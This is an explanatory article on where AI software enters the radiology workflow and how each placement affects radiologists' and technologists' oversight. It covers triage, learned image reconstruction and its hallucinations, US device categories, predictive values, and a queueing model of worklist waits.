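# AI in the radiology workflow: where it is placed and how each placement changes the radiologist's oversight

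## Where can AI enter the path from scan to report?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to find and follow disease. A technologist (in Britain, a radiographer) operates the scanner. A radiologist, a doctor with specialist training, interprets the images and writes a report. The doctor who requested the exam then acts on the report. Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology mostly means software trained on large numbers of past exams to recognise patterns in images or, more recently, to write text.

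AI can act at almost any point between the request for a scan and the finished report, and where it acts matters as much as how accurate it is. An algorithm that recognises a blood clot might move an exam up the reading list, draw a box around the clot, send a message to a specialist's phone or put a sentence into the report. Where the algorithm acts determines who could catch the same mistake and how much time they have.

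### One exam, from order to release

A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, and wants a CT pulmonary angiogram. For this scan, the technologist times an injection of contrast dye so that the lung arteries appear bright and a clot shows up as a dark gap.

The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient file. The order then passes to the radiology information system (RIS), which the department uses to schedule and track exams. AI can enter as early as this stage, through decision-support software that compares the stated reason for the exam with guidelines and may suggest a different test or none. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes a commercial product that cut the share of low-utility exams from 11% to 5.4%. The paper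 also cites a finding that up to 81% of imaging requests are incomplete. An incomplete request makes it harder for the radiologist to check the software's output later, because the patient's history may be the best thing to compare it with.

Next, a radiologist, or a technologist following the department's standing rules, chooses the protocol, which specifies the scanner settings, the body region and the timing of the dye. The technologist then positions the patient and runs the scan, which produces raw X-ray measurements that no one can read as a picture. Reconstruction, usually done on the scanner's own computer, turns these measurements into cross-sectional images. AI can alter the images at this step by filling in detail or removing noise.

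The scanner sends the finished images to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software that stores images and shows them to radiologists. The exam also joins the worklist, the queue of exams waiting to be read. Without AI, a department typically reads exams marked urgent first, then the rest in order of arrival. An AI triage tool changes that order by flagging exams with a suspected urgent finding.

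A radiologist then opens the exam and reads it. *Comprehensive review of pulmonary embolism imaging* explains that reading this scan means following the lung arteries down to their sixth-order branches or smaller, and that breathing motion, uneven flow of dye, lymph nodes and forks in the vessels make this harder. The radiologist may not be in the building. Clinical directors of UK departments estimated that outside companies report about 28% of CT scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report*.

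The radiologist dictates the report into reporting software or edits an AI-generated draft, then signs it. Signing makes the report final and the radiologist responsible for it. The released report appears in the EHR, where the emergency doctor reads it and starts or withholds blood thinners. If the clot is large, the radiologist telephones the doctor before the report appears there.

In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divided the workflow into nine stages, which also include insurance approval and billing, scheduling, and patient follow-up. They found that research clusters toward the end, around image analysis and reporting.

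### Who receives the output first

Erik Ranschaert, a radiologist and at the time president of the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, described three ways to connect image-analysis software to this chain in a webinar that AuntMinnieEurope covered in *How to integrate AI into radiology workflow*. With AI on demand, the radiologist sends chosen images from the PACS to the AI server and waits for the result. This leaves the radiologist in full control but adds a manual step and some delay. With automatic analysis, the scanner sends every exam to the server in the background, and the result reaches the PACS before anyone starts reading. The server can also send its result straight to the RIS and EHR as a preliminary report. This is the fastest route, but Ranschaert warned that the referring doctor may notice an error before the radiologist does.

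Alerts can also go to the people who treat the patient. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network where software checks scans for embolism and strain on the right side of the heart, then alerts a response team that arranges transfers and interventions. Transfers rose from 36 to 72 in the first year. This before-and-after count cannot separate the software's effect from other changes in the network, and more transfers do not necessarily mean better care. The example does show that an AI output can prompt a patient's transfer between hospitals.

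"Review before effect" means that a clinician checks the AI output before it changes anything for the patient. The placements differ sharply on this. Most rows below correspond to tasks listed in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*.

| What the AI changes | Who sees its output first | Review before effect? | Can someone still reverse an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of exam (advice at ordering) | The ordering doctor | Yes; the doctor can ignore the advice | Yes, until the scan |
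| Positioning and scan settings | The technologist | Yes, if the technologist checks them; the radiologist sees only the result | Only by scanning again |
| The image itself (reconstruction, noise removal) | The technologist, then the radiologist, as a finished image | No; neither sees what the software altered | Only while the scanner holds the raw data, or by scanning again |
| The order of the worklist (triage tool) | The radiologist, as a flag or a reordered list | No; the new order applies at once | The radiologist still reads the exam, but cannot give back lost waiting time |
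| Who hears of a suspected finding (alert to the treating team) | The treating team | Not by a radiologist, unless the team waits for one | Until the team transfers or treats the patient |
| Marks, scores or measurements on the image | The radiologist | Yes | Yes, until signing; afterwards by a corrected report |
| The wording of the report (draft report) | The radiologist | Yes, at signing | Yes, until signing; afterwards by a corrected report |
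| The contents of the record (preliminary result sent directly) | The referring doctor | No radiologist review | By a later report, if the doctor has not yet acted |
| The number of human readers (rule-out) | The remaining reader, or no one | Reduced or absent | Only if someone reopens the exam |
| What happens after reading (software compares report and image) | The radiologist or a second reviewer | Yes; a person decides whether to amend the report | Often, though the doctor may have acted on the first version |

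Rule-out means using AI to declare exams normal so that they get less human reading or none. It is at the opposite end of the range from marking an image, because its purpose is to remove a reader. Triage is harder to classify. A radiologist still reads every exam, so no diagnosis depends on the software, but by then the software has already reordered the queue and made other patients wait longer.

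### How US law defines the placements

US device regulation sorts much of this software by what it shows and to whom, so two products built on the same network may count as different devices. The definitions are in eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the federal rules on food, drugs and medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates computer-aided triage (CADt) tools under 21 CFR 892.2080. A CADt tool notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive exam is ready for review. It may not mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove an exam from the reading queue. Ordinary reading remains the default for every exam, flagged or not. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry also bars the software from giving any information from its image analysis other than the triage and notification. The manufacturer has to show that the triage works, for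 example that clinicians get to flagged images sooner.

Detection aids (CADe, under 892.2070) mark parts of an image that may be abnormal to direct the reader's attention, which triage tools may not do. Their definition excludes triage, recommending a diagnosis, and replacing a qualified radiologist's review. Diagnosis aids (CADx, under 892.2060) characterise a lesion as more or less suspicious for cancer and leave the decision to the clinician. A combined category, 892.2090, covers software that finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings. For all three categories, the manufacturer must show that readers perform better with the device than without it, which is a different kind of evidence from a shorter wait.

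Two further categories are image processing systems (892.2050), which enhance, segment or measure images for a trained practitioner to interpret, and acquisition guidance systems (892.2100), which guide the operator towards a better image during acquisition. In June 2026 the FDA added a category (892.2055) for measurement software that the manufacturer may modify after authorisation, within a plan fixed in advance.

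For the patient with the suspected clot, the AI's category determines what information the radiologist gets. A CADt flag places the exam near the top of the list but doesn't show where the clot might be. If the radiologist finds nothing, they must either search the whole arterial tree again or trust their first search. The radiologist can check a CADe mark in seconds, but the mark also influences where they look.

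None of these definitions covers software that writes the report, and the triage definition would not cover a tool that removed normal exams from the queue. The boundaries may change, since the FDA published a notice in December 2025, *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification*, on exempting detection, diagnosis and triage devices from the usual review before sale.

### Sensitivity, specificity and what a flag is worth

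Sensitivity is the share of diseased exams that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free exams that it leaves unflagged. Manufacturers and researchers usually report these two measures, but a radiologist looking at a flag needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition, such as a clot. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of exams in the queue that show the condition.

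Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a department runs it on 1,000 CT pulmonary angiograms, of which 100 show a clot (a prevalence of 10%). The tool flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Of the 900 exams without a clot, it wrongly flags 45 and leaves 855 unflagged. The radiologist sees 135 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 90/135, or 67%. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged exam is free of clot, is 855/865, or about 99%.

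Now run the same tool on 1,000 chest CTs that doctors ordered for other reasons, and let 20 of them contain an unsuspected clot. The tool catches 18, misses 2, and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of 67 flags are right, or 27%. The software has not changed, but most of its alarms are now false. The negative predictive value has risen to 99.8%, which sounds like an improvement and mostly reflects how few clots there were to miss. In general:

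positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Radiologists also miss findings and raise false alarms, but in different proportions from the software. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared the two, separately and together, on the same kind of scan at three centres. The software alone missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms. Radiologists alone missed 17 and raised 12 false alarms. Radiologists working with the software missed 2 and raised 5 false alarms. In one of its false alarms, the software had mistaken lymph nodes near the root of the lung for a clot. The combined result is what one would hope for when radiologists and software fail on different exams and the radiologists can recognise the software's mistakes.

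All such figures depend on a reference standard, a judgement of which patients really had a clot. For this disease, the usual standard is the CT itself, which is imperfect. In PIOPED II, a large trial cited in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, CT angiography had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%. Researchers who score software against the routine report will count some of the radiologist's errors as the software's. To address this, expert chest radiologists will re-read a subset of the scans in the study planned in *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*.

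### Three conditions for effective oversight

Oversight is effective when the clinician sees the software's output in time, can tell when it is wrong, and has the time and authority to overrule it. Having a clinician somewhere after the software in the workflow is not enough to make its use safe.

A radiologist sees the AI's output in time if they see it before it takes effect. This is easy when the AI marks an image they are reading, but it doesn't happen when they first learn of a preliminary result because the ward calls about it. Reconstruction is harder to classify, because the radiologist looks at the AI's output on every exam but never sees the image the scanner would have produced without the AI.

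To tell that an output is wrong, the clinician needs evidence that does not come from the software, such as the images themselves, earlier exams or the patient's history. A clinician can use this evidence to check a lymph node that the software has labelled as a clot, but nothing on the screen shows that noise removal has smoothed out a small clot. Clinicians may also accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it, a tendency called automation bias. Explanations from the software may not help much. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding AI-generated explanations did not reverse the drop.

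The department, more than the software, determines whether radiologists have the time and authority to oversee AI. The same review argues that the radiologist must keep the final power to override the software, and that designers should build in an explicit way to do so. That power is of little use to a radiologist who has no time to exercise it. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. A radiologist quoted in the Royal College of Radiologists census said that checking stroke software also slows reading, and that the software is often wrong and the report then has to explain why. This checking is part of oversight working as intended, but it takes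 time, and by the College's count the UK is short of about 2,300 radiologists.

### Which uses are common

That census, which covers every radiology department in the UK, gives the best recent figures by placement. In 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024 (the College's statement *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). The most common use was helping to interpret images (58% of departments), followed by image acquisition (41%) and prioritisation (26%). Only 12% used AI to manage referrals and appointments, and 11% to draft reports.

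The College thinks the acquisition figure may be too low, since the software is often built into the scanner and staff may not notice it. This is also a problem for oversight, because a department cannot review a step it does not know is automated.

AI had modest effects on workload. Among directors whose departments used it for interpretation, 13% said it reduced work and 15% said it added work. Report drafting had the best results, with 24% reporting less work, though few departments had tried it. More directors said acquisition tools added work than said they reduced it, which the College suggests is because faster scanners produce more scans to read.

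American figures are patchier. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of surveyed neuroradiology departments used AI, mainly for stroke, with fewer using it for report generation or image quality. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reported that 47% of 215 surveyed breast radiologists had cancer detection software in place. Counting radiologists instead of departments gives a lower figure, as expected, because a department with a single stroke tool counts as a user even if most of its radiologists never open it. When the teleradiology company Everlight surveyed 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 57% did not use AI routinely, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*.

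Device counts show what companies may sell. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. Automated image processing software was the largest group, with 305, followed by CT systems with 103, MRI systems with 100 and triage software with 86. Nearly a quarter of the whole list, 399 entries, was imaging equipment with AI built in. Successive versions of one product count as separate authorisations. For example, 35 entries from the company Aidoc correspond to six product names, mostly triage software cleared for one finding after another.

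Authorisation is also poor evidence of how well people catch the software's errors. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the submission summaries of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 5% of them prospectively and 8% with a human in the loop.

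## What can go wrong before the radiologist sees an image?

Before a radiologist opens an exam, software may have chosen the protocol, set the scanner table's height, lowered the radiation dose and reconstructed the image from incomplete data. A person can usually notice a mistake in protocol or positioning, such as a missing contrast injection or a lung cut off at the edge, but a mistake in reconstruction may not be visible because the result looks like a good scan.

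### Choosing the protocol

People already get protocols wrong, partly because requests are incomplete. One neuroradiology department found 140 protocol problems in 4,244 MRI exams, according to a study cited in *Automated Protocol Suggestions for Cranial MRI Examinations Using Locally Fine-tuned BERT Models*.

*Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* (Hallinan, Leow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could supply the missing details in 608 past MRI requests at a Singapore hospital. The model read each request alongside notes from the patient's record and listed anything relevant, such as a tumour, an infection or previous surgery. A fixed script then applied the hospital's rules to that list. It selected contrast dye if any item was positive, unless the model had also found kidney failure or another reason to avoid the dye. A person can audit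 this design easily because both the list and the rules are readable.

The system chose the right body region and contrast setting in 93.1% of cases, judged against two senior radiologists. Two general radiologists scored 91.4% and 92.1%, and these differences could be due to chance. However, the researchers selected the relevant notes by hand, which is a large part of the work, and no patient was scanned on the system's advice.

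Even with 93% accuracy, the system got 42 of the 608 protocols wrong. A radiologist cannot correct a wrong protocol at the workstation. If the scan needed contrast and the patient didn't get it, the radiologist may find out after the patient has gone home, when the only remedy is a second appointment.

A radiologist can guard against protocol errors by approving every protocol before the scan. *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* simulated this workflow and found that with a model's suggestions, residents worked 14% faster and radiologists 12% faster, and their accuracy improved. Approving every protocol still takes time, so a department may prefer to review only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* cites a brain MRI classifier that handled about two-thirds of requests with 95% accuracy and flagged the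 rest for manual review. But its choices for the flagged requests were also right 92% of the time, so the flag did little to separate hard cases from easy ones. At those rates, 300 requests would include about 10 errors among the 200 that no one reviewed and 8 among the 100 that someone did.

### Positioning, image checks and dose

In a CT scanner, the X-ray tube and detector rotate around a fixed point, and the patient's body should be centred on it. Technologists usually set the table height by eye, using laser lines, while AI positioning systems typically use a camera above the table. Centring affects the radiation dose. As *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI* explains, the scanner takes a quick overview image and uses it to estimate how thick each part of the body is and how much radiation it needs. A patient who lies too close to the tube looks larger in that image,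 so the scanner may deliver more radiation than necessary.

El Rai and colleagues cite a study of 220 COVID-19 patients in which AI positioning raised centring accuracy from 92% to 99% and reduced the radiation dose by 16%. They also cite software that judges whether a breast is correctly positioned for a mammogram, with 96.5% accuracy for the view from above and 93.3% for the angled view. Such checks are most useful while the patient is still in the room and the technologist can repeat the image. Abdullah (2025) makes this case for real-time feedback in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Image Quality*. The danger is that the software accepts an inadequate image and the patient goes home before it is repeated. El Rai and colleagues found no prospective multi-hospital study linking AI positioning to fewer repeat exams.

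The department also decides how much noise (random grain) it will tolerate in the raw data, and the scanner sets the dose to match. The more the department trusts its reconstruction software to remove noise afterwards, the more noise it can tolerate and the lower the dose can be.

### How learned reconstruction makes an image

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray the body absorbs along many paths. Filtered back projection, the traditional way to turn these measurements into an image, sharpens each set and projects it back across the image from the direction it came from, so that the overlaps form the picture. At low doses, few photons reach the detector, so random variation has a larger effect on the measurements, and this method turns that variation into grain and streaks.

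Iterative reconstruction reduces the grain. In its fullest form, the computer starts with a guess at the image, simulates the measurements that this guess would produce, compares them with the real ones and corrects the guess, many times over. Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as minimising the sum of two terms:

mismatch with the measurements + strength × penalty for implausible images

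Engineers write the penalty by hand. It might favour similar values at neighbouring points while preserving sharp edges. A penalty that is too weak leaves noise in the image, and one that is too strong blurs away small or faint structures.

Learned reconstruction replaces the hand-designed penalty with a neural network. Developers train the network on pairs of images or measurements, one degraded and one high-quality, until its output for the degraded version resembles the high-quality one. Some networks clean the raw measurements, some clean a finished image, and others alternate between a network step and a check against the measurements.

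In MRI the main aim is speed. The scanner collects samples of the image's spatial frequencies (together called k-space) one after another, and it can finish sooner by skipping some. Write *x* for the true image, *A* for the process that turns an image into measurements, and *y* for the measurements, so that *y = Ax*. When the scanner skips samples, there are patterns *d* that leave no trace in the measurements, so *Ad = 0*. It follows that

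*A(x + d) = Ax + Ad = y*

The image with the pattern *d* and the image without it fit the measurements equally well. If *d* is a small lesion, no one can tell from the measurements whether it is there.

Infinitely many images fit the same scan data (Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, *Mind the Detail*, 2025), and the image a reconstruction network produces depends on its training images. Small, rare abnormalities are scarce in training data, so the network may show healthy tissue in their place. It can also add a structure that the patient does not have. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers took details from annotated abnormalities in MRI scans, kept the part that an accelerated scan barely registers, and added it to an image. The reconstruction generally resembled the image without the detail. Checking the reconstruction against the measurements does not reveal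 the loss, because the images with and without the detail both pass.

Older methods also lose detail, but the loss is easier to see. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) says that hand-designed penalties tend to over-smooth the image, which users can reduce by lowering the penalty's strength. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues define a hallucination as an error that looks plausible to the person using the image. They argue that a learned method could lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it makes fewer harmful errors, because clinicians are less likely to recognise its errors. The visible effects vary by organ. For prostate MRI, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that over-smoothing can imitate the smudged look of a tumour and that subtle findings near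 the edge of the gland can disappear.

### Small lesions at a reduced dose

The clearest CT evidence comes from Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times during one contrast injection, at the standard radiation dose, about 54% of it and about 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan with both an iterative method and a deep learning method. Two radiologists searched for lesions without knowing the dose or the method. A third had used all earlier and later imaging to establish which lesions were real. The table counts a lesion as found if at least one reader marked it with reasonable confidence.

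| Dose | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver (CT units) | Lesions up to 10 mm found (of 233) | Lesions of 11–20 mm found (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Iterative | 11.2 | 185 (79%) | 104 (90%) |
| Standard | Learned | 7.0 | 184 (79%) | 105 (91%) |
| Medium | Iterative | 13.5 | 130 (56%) | 92 (80%) |
| Medium | Learned | 8.1 | 128 (55%) | 99 (86%) |
| Low | Iterative | 15.4 | 102 (44%) | 99 (86%) |
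| Low | Learned | 8.8 | 105 (45%) | 100 (87%) |

The low-dose images made with the learned method had less noise than the standard-dose images made with the iterative method (8.8 against 11.2), yet readers found 45% of the small lesions in the low-dose images and 79% in the standard-dose ones. The two methods performed about equally at every dose, so the lower dose caused the loss of information. The learned method then removed the grain from which a radiologist would have recognized that loss.

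The study covers one manufacturer's software and one kind of patient. The reduced-dose scans were also taken slightly longer after the injection, which may have made lesions a little harder to see. For lesions over 10 mm, detection was not significantly lower on reduced-dose images with learned reconstruction than on standard-dose images with iterative reconstruction, so a lower dose may be reasonable where small lesions matter less.

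The patient with a suspected lung clot from the previous section could face the same trade-off. *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* (Sender, Böttcher and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 patients scanned under one hospital's old protocol with 155 scanned after it switched to learned reconstruction and a lower dose. The median dose fell by 41%, and readers rated the new images at least as good as the old ones. Noise fell by 39% in the main lung artery but did not change significantly in the smaller segmental arteries. The researchers did not analyse how accurately radiologists detected clots. Given the liver results, good image ratings are weak evidence that small clots remain visible.

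### Errors in accelerated MRI

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also from the FDA, describes a tool that compares a reconstruction with a fully sampled reference, patch by patch. On four brain images at threefold acceleration, the tool flagged 43 of 196 patches in the learned reconstruction, 42 in the reconstruction with a handwritten penalty, and 60 in the plain reconstruction from the same reduced data. It flagged 2 in the plain reconstruction from full data. The learned image looked as good as the original to the eye, but when the team reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer, nearly all showed some anomaly, such as a missing fold in the brain's surface or thickened grey matter.

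This test was deliberately hard because the developers had trained the network on adult brains, and these scans came from children. The 22% rate shows that the learned method improved on plain reconstruction but did not recover what the scanner had skipped. It does not estimate the rate in hospitals.

Whether a reconstructed MRI image is fit for diagnosis depends heavily on how much the scan was accelerated. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* cites a study of one widely used network in which 100% of images were fit for general diagnosis at fourfold acceleration, 62% at eightfold and 3% at twelvefold. The paper also cites clinical studies in which fourfold images were interchangeable with full scans.

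Standard quality scores can miss the errors that matter most because they average over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing a 100 mm³ stroke, roughly 6 mm across, would change one common score by about 0.03 decibels, too little for anyone to notice. Of the 263 studies they reviewed, only 18 recorded both such a score and a reader's assessment on the same data. Their review does not show how often reconstruction erases a lesion in clinical use, and nobody seems to have measured that.

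Evidence on commercial products is even more limited. Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025), in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 14 products, up to June 2024. They found none for four products. For the other ten, they assessed 21 articles, of which four measured diagnostic performance prospectively. None had a prospective group of more than 100 patients, and none analysed hallucinations. Larger studies have since appeared. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* reports a prospective comparison in 166 patients, in which three readers preferred the faster deep-learning images. But the comparison relies largely on readers' ratings on a five-point scale, and higher-rated images do not necessarily lead to better diagnosis. In one study that Fransen and colleagues reviewed, readers rated AI-synthesised spine images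 higher than real ones but agreed slightly less about what the images showed.

### What the technologist can and cannot catch

The technologist is the first overseer of everything up to this point in the exam, and often the only one who can act in time. Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, gives the example of a CT scan for a suspected lung clot in which the scanner sets the protocol automatically. The technologist notices that the patient has poor kidney function, lowers the contrast dose and records the change, whereas a radiologist reading the exam an hour later would be too late to change the dose.

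A technologist can also spot the wrong body part, a badly centred patient, breathing motion or dye that arrived too late, and can repeat the scan if necessary. A protocol that is wrong for the clinical question is harder to spot when the request leaves out the history. A technologist has almost no chance of noticing a lesion that the reconstruction has removed, because technologists judge whether an image is sharp, complete and free of obvious artefacts, and learned reconstruction produces images that meet these criteria.

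Automation can also remove the moments when people check. Hayes argues that when a system fills in the protocol, adjusts the settings and updates the queue as one sequence, the radiographer no longer has a natural point to stop and think. Hayes recommends training students on deliberately faulty settings and images. The argument relies on analogy with other automated work, and Hayes acknowledges that the effect of such training needs direct study.

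### Second reconstructions, phantoms and version records

A department can keep a conventional reconstruction next to the learned one. On CT this needs no extra scan, because the computer can make both from the same raw data. If a suspicious structure appears only in the learned version, the radiologist has reason to doubt it. The department has to set this up in advance, since scanners usually overwrite raw data within days. Keeping both also gives radiologists more images to look through.

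A second reconstruction is much less useful for finding what is missing, because it comes from the same reduced measurements. In the liver study, readers missed about as many small lesions on the iterative images as on the learned ones. In accelerated MRI, plain reconstruction has too many artefacts to be a good reference. Morshuis and colleagues propose generating several different images that all fit the measurements, so that a doctor can see where the data are ambiguous and scan again if needed. On knee scans, this reduced missed abnormalities, but the test used a detection algorithm in place of radiologists.

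Phantom tests use an object with known contents in place of a patient. They are good at revealing a faulty scanner or a drop in sharpness, but reveal little about hallucinations. Kc and colleagues explain that the usual phantoms contain simple shapes, such as discs and wires, on a uniform background, and a network's behaviour on these does not predict its behaviour on anatomy. In the liver study, Njølstad and colleagues chose the strongest setting of the learned method partly because it had improved the detection of faint lesions in phantoms, but it brought no improvement in patients. Sender and colleagues used a phantom containing tubes of contrast dye to decide how far to cut the dose. Their results suggested that a 71% cut would preserve the signal-to-noise ratio in a normal-weight patient. They cautiously chose a setting that cut the phantom's dose by 50%, but tubes of dye cannot show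 whether a small clot would still be visible.

Qurashi recommends testing each reconstruction on the diagnostic task it will serve, tracking software versions and having a clear procedure for returning to conventional reconstruction. Tracking versions matters because changing the reconstruction can affect what radiologists find. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, readers missed some brain metastases on images from one learned method and found them on images from another. A department that updates its scanner software without telling the radiologists could see its detection rate rise or fall and not know why.

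## Who waits longer when AI reorders the worklist?

When a triage tool moves an exam up the worklist, it pushes other exams down. The tool gives the department no extra reading time, so flagged patients wait less because other patients wait longer. How much longer they wait depends on how many exams the tool flags and how busy the list is.

### The worklist as a queue

Thompson, Levine and colleagues, all scientists at the FDA, used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how much time a triage tool saves (*Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, 2024). In their model, exams wait for a radiologist much as customers wait for a cashier.

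The arrival rate is the number of exams that join the list per hour, and the reading rate is the number that one radiologist can read per hour. The traffic intensity is the arrival rate divided by the combined reading rate of the radiologists on duty. It runs from 0 in an idle department to 1 in a department with no spare capacity. A queue forms even below 1, because exams arrive in clumps and some take much longer to read than others.

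The model assumes that when an exam is flagged, the radiologist stops the current exam, reads the flagged one, then resumes where they left off. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish what they are reading, but they chose interruption because it shows the tool at its best.

The simplest version, which Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, call the baseline model, has one radiologist, no other emergencies, and equal average reading times for exams with and without the disease. The share of exams that the tool flags is the sum of its correct and false alarms:

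flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If the radiologist reads exams in order of arrival (first-in, first-out), the average wait before reading is:

wait without AI = reading time × traffic intensity ÷ (1 − traffic intensity)

As traffic intensity approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. With AI, flagged exams interrupt all the others, so they queue only behind one another. The same formula gives their wait if it counts only the flagged traffic, which is the flagged share × traffic intensity:

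wait if flagged = reading time × flagged traffic ÷ (1 − flagged traffic)

An unflagged exam waits for the exams ahead of it and also for every flagged exam that arrives in the meantime. A formula from Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, another FDA paper, simplifies in this case to:

wait if unflagged = wait without AI × [1 + flagged share ÷ (1 − flagged traffic)]

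Some patients with the disease are in the flagged group and the rest, whom the tool missed, are in the unflagged group. Their average wait is therefore:

average wait with disease = sensitivity × wait if flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × wait if unflagged

### A worked example

Suppose one radiologist can read 12 exams an hour, or one every 5 minutes on average, and 10 arrive each hour. The traffic intensity is 10/12, or 0.83. Without AI, the average wait is 5 × 0.83 ÷ 0.17, which is 25 minutes.

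Suppose we add a triage tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of exams show the disease. Of every 100 exams, the tool correctly flags 9, wrongly flags 9, misses 1 and correctly leaves 81 unflagged. The flagged share is 18%, so the flagged traffic is 0.18 × 0.83, or about 0.15.

Flagged exams wait an average of 5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.9 minutes. Unflagged exams wait 25 × (1 + 0.18 ÷ 0.85), or 30.3 minutes. Patients with the disease wait an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 30.3, or 3.8 minutes, which is 21 minutes less than before. But the one in ten whom the tool misses waits about 5 minutes longer than before.

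The average wait across all 100 exams is still 25 minutes, because 18 waits of 0.9 minutes and 82 waits of 30.3 minutes add up to the same total as before.

The next table repeats the calculation for a quiet list and a congested one. Only the number of arrivals changes.

| | Quiet | Busy | Congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 6 | 10 | 11.4 |
| Traffic intensity | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
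| Average wait without AI (minutes) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 95.0 |
| Flagged exams | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unflagged exams, including missed patients | 6.0 | 30.3 | 115.6 |
| All patients with the disease | 1.0 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Time saved for patients with the disease, on average | 4.0 | 21.2 | 82.5 |
| Extra wait for a missed patient | 1.0 | 5.3 | 20.6 |

The tool's benefit and harm both grow with congestion. On the quiet list, it barely changes anyone's wait. On the congested list, it shortens the wait of the average patient with the disease by more than 80 minutes, but a patient whose disease it misses waits about 20 minutes longer. That extra wait is close to a fifth of the original wait in all three columns, because it depends mainly on the flagged share, which stays at 18%.

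These are long-run averages under constant conditions. At 11.4 arrivals an hour, a list that starts empty would take days to reach them, so the last column is not a forecast for a single shift.

A short delay matters more for some diseases than for others. For strokes caused by a blockage in a large brain artery, Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.9% of patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts. If the same rate applies to delays, and treatment starts only after the scan is read, about 5 in 100 patients whose strokes the AI missed would end up with more disability after an extra 21-minute wait.

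### What changes the result

If the radiologist finishes the current exam before opening a flagged one, flagged exams on the busy list wait 4.9 minutes instead of 0.9, and unflagged exams wait 29.4 instead of 30.3. The average wait for patients with the disease rises from 3.8 to 7.4 minutes, still far below 25 minutes. Letting radiologists finish therefore gives up a little of the benefit and makes little difference to patients whose disease the AI missed. It also avoids interrupted reads, after which a radiologist may need time to find their place in the scan. The model doesn't include that time.

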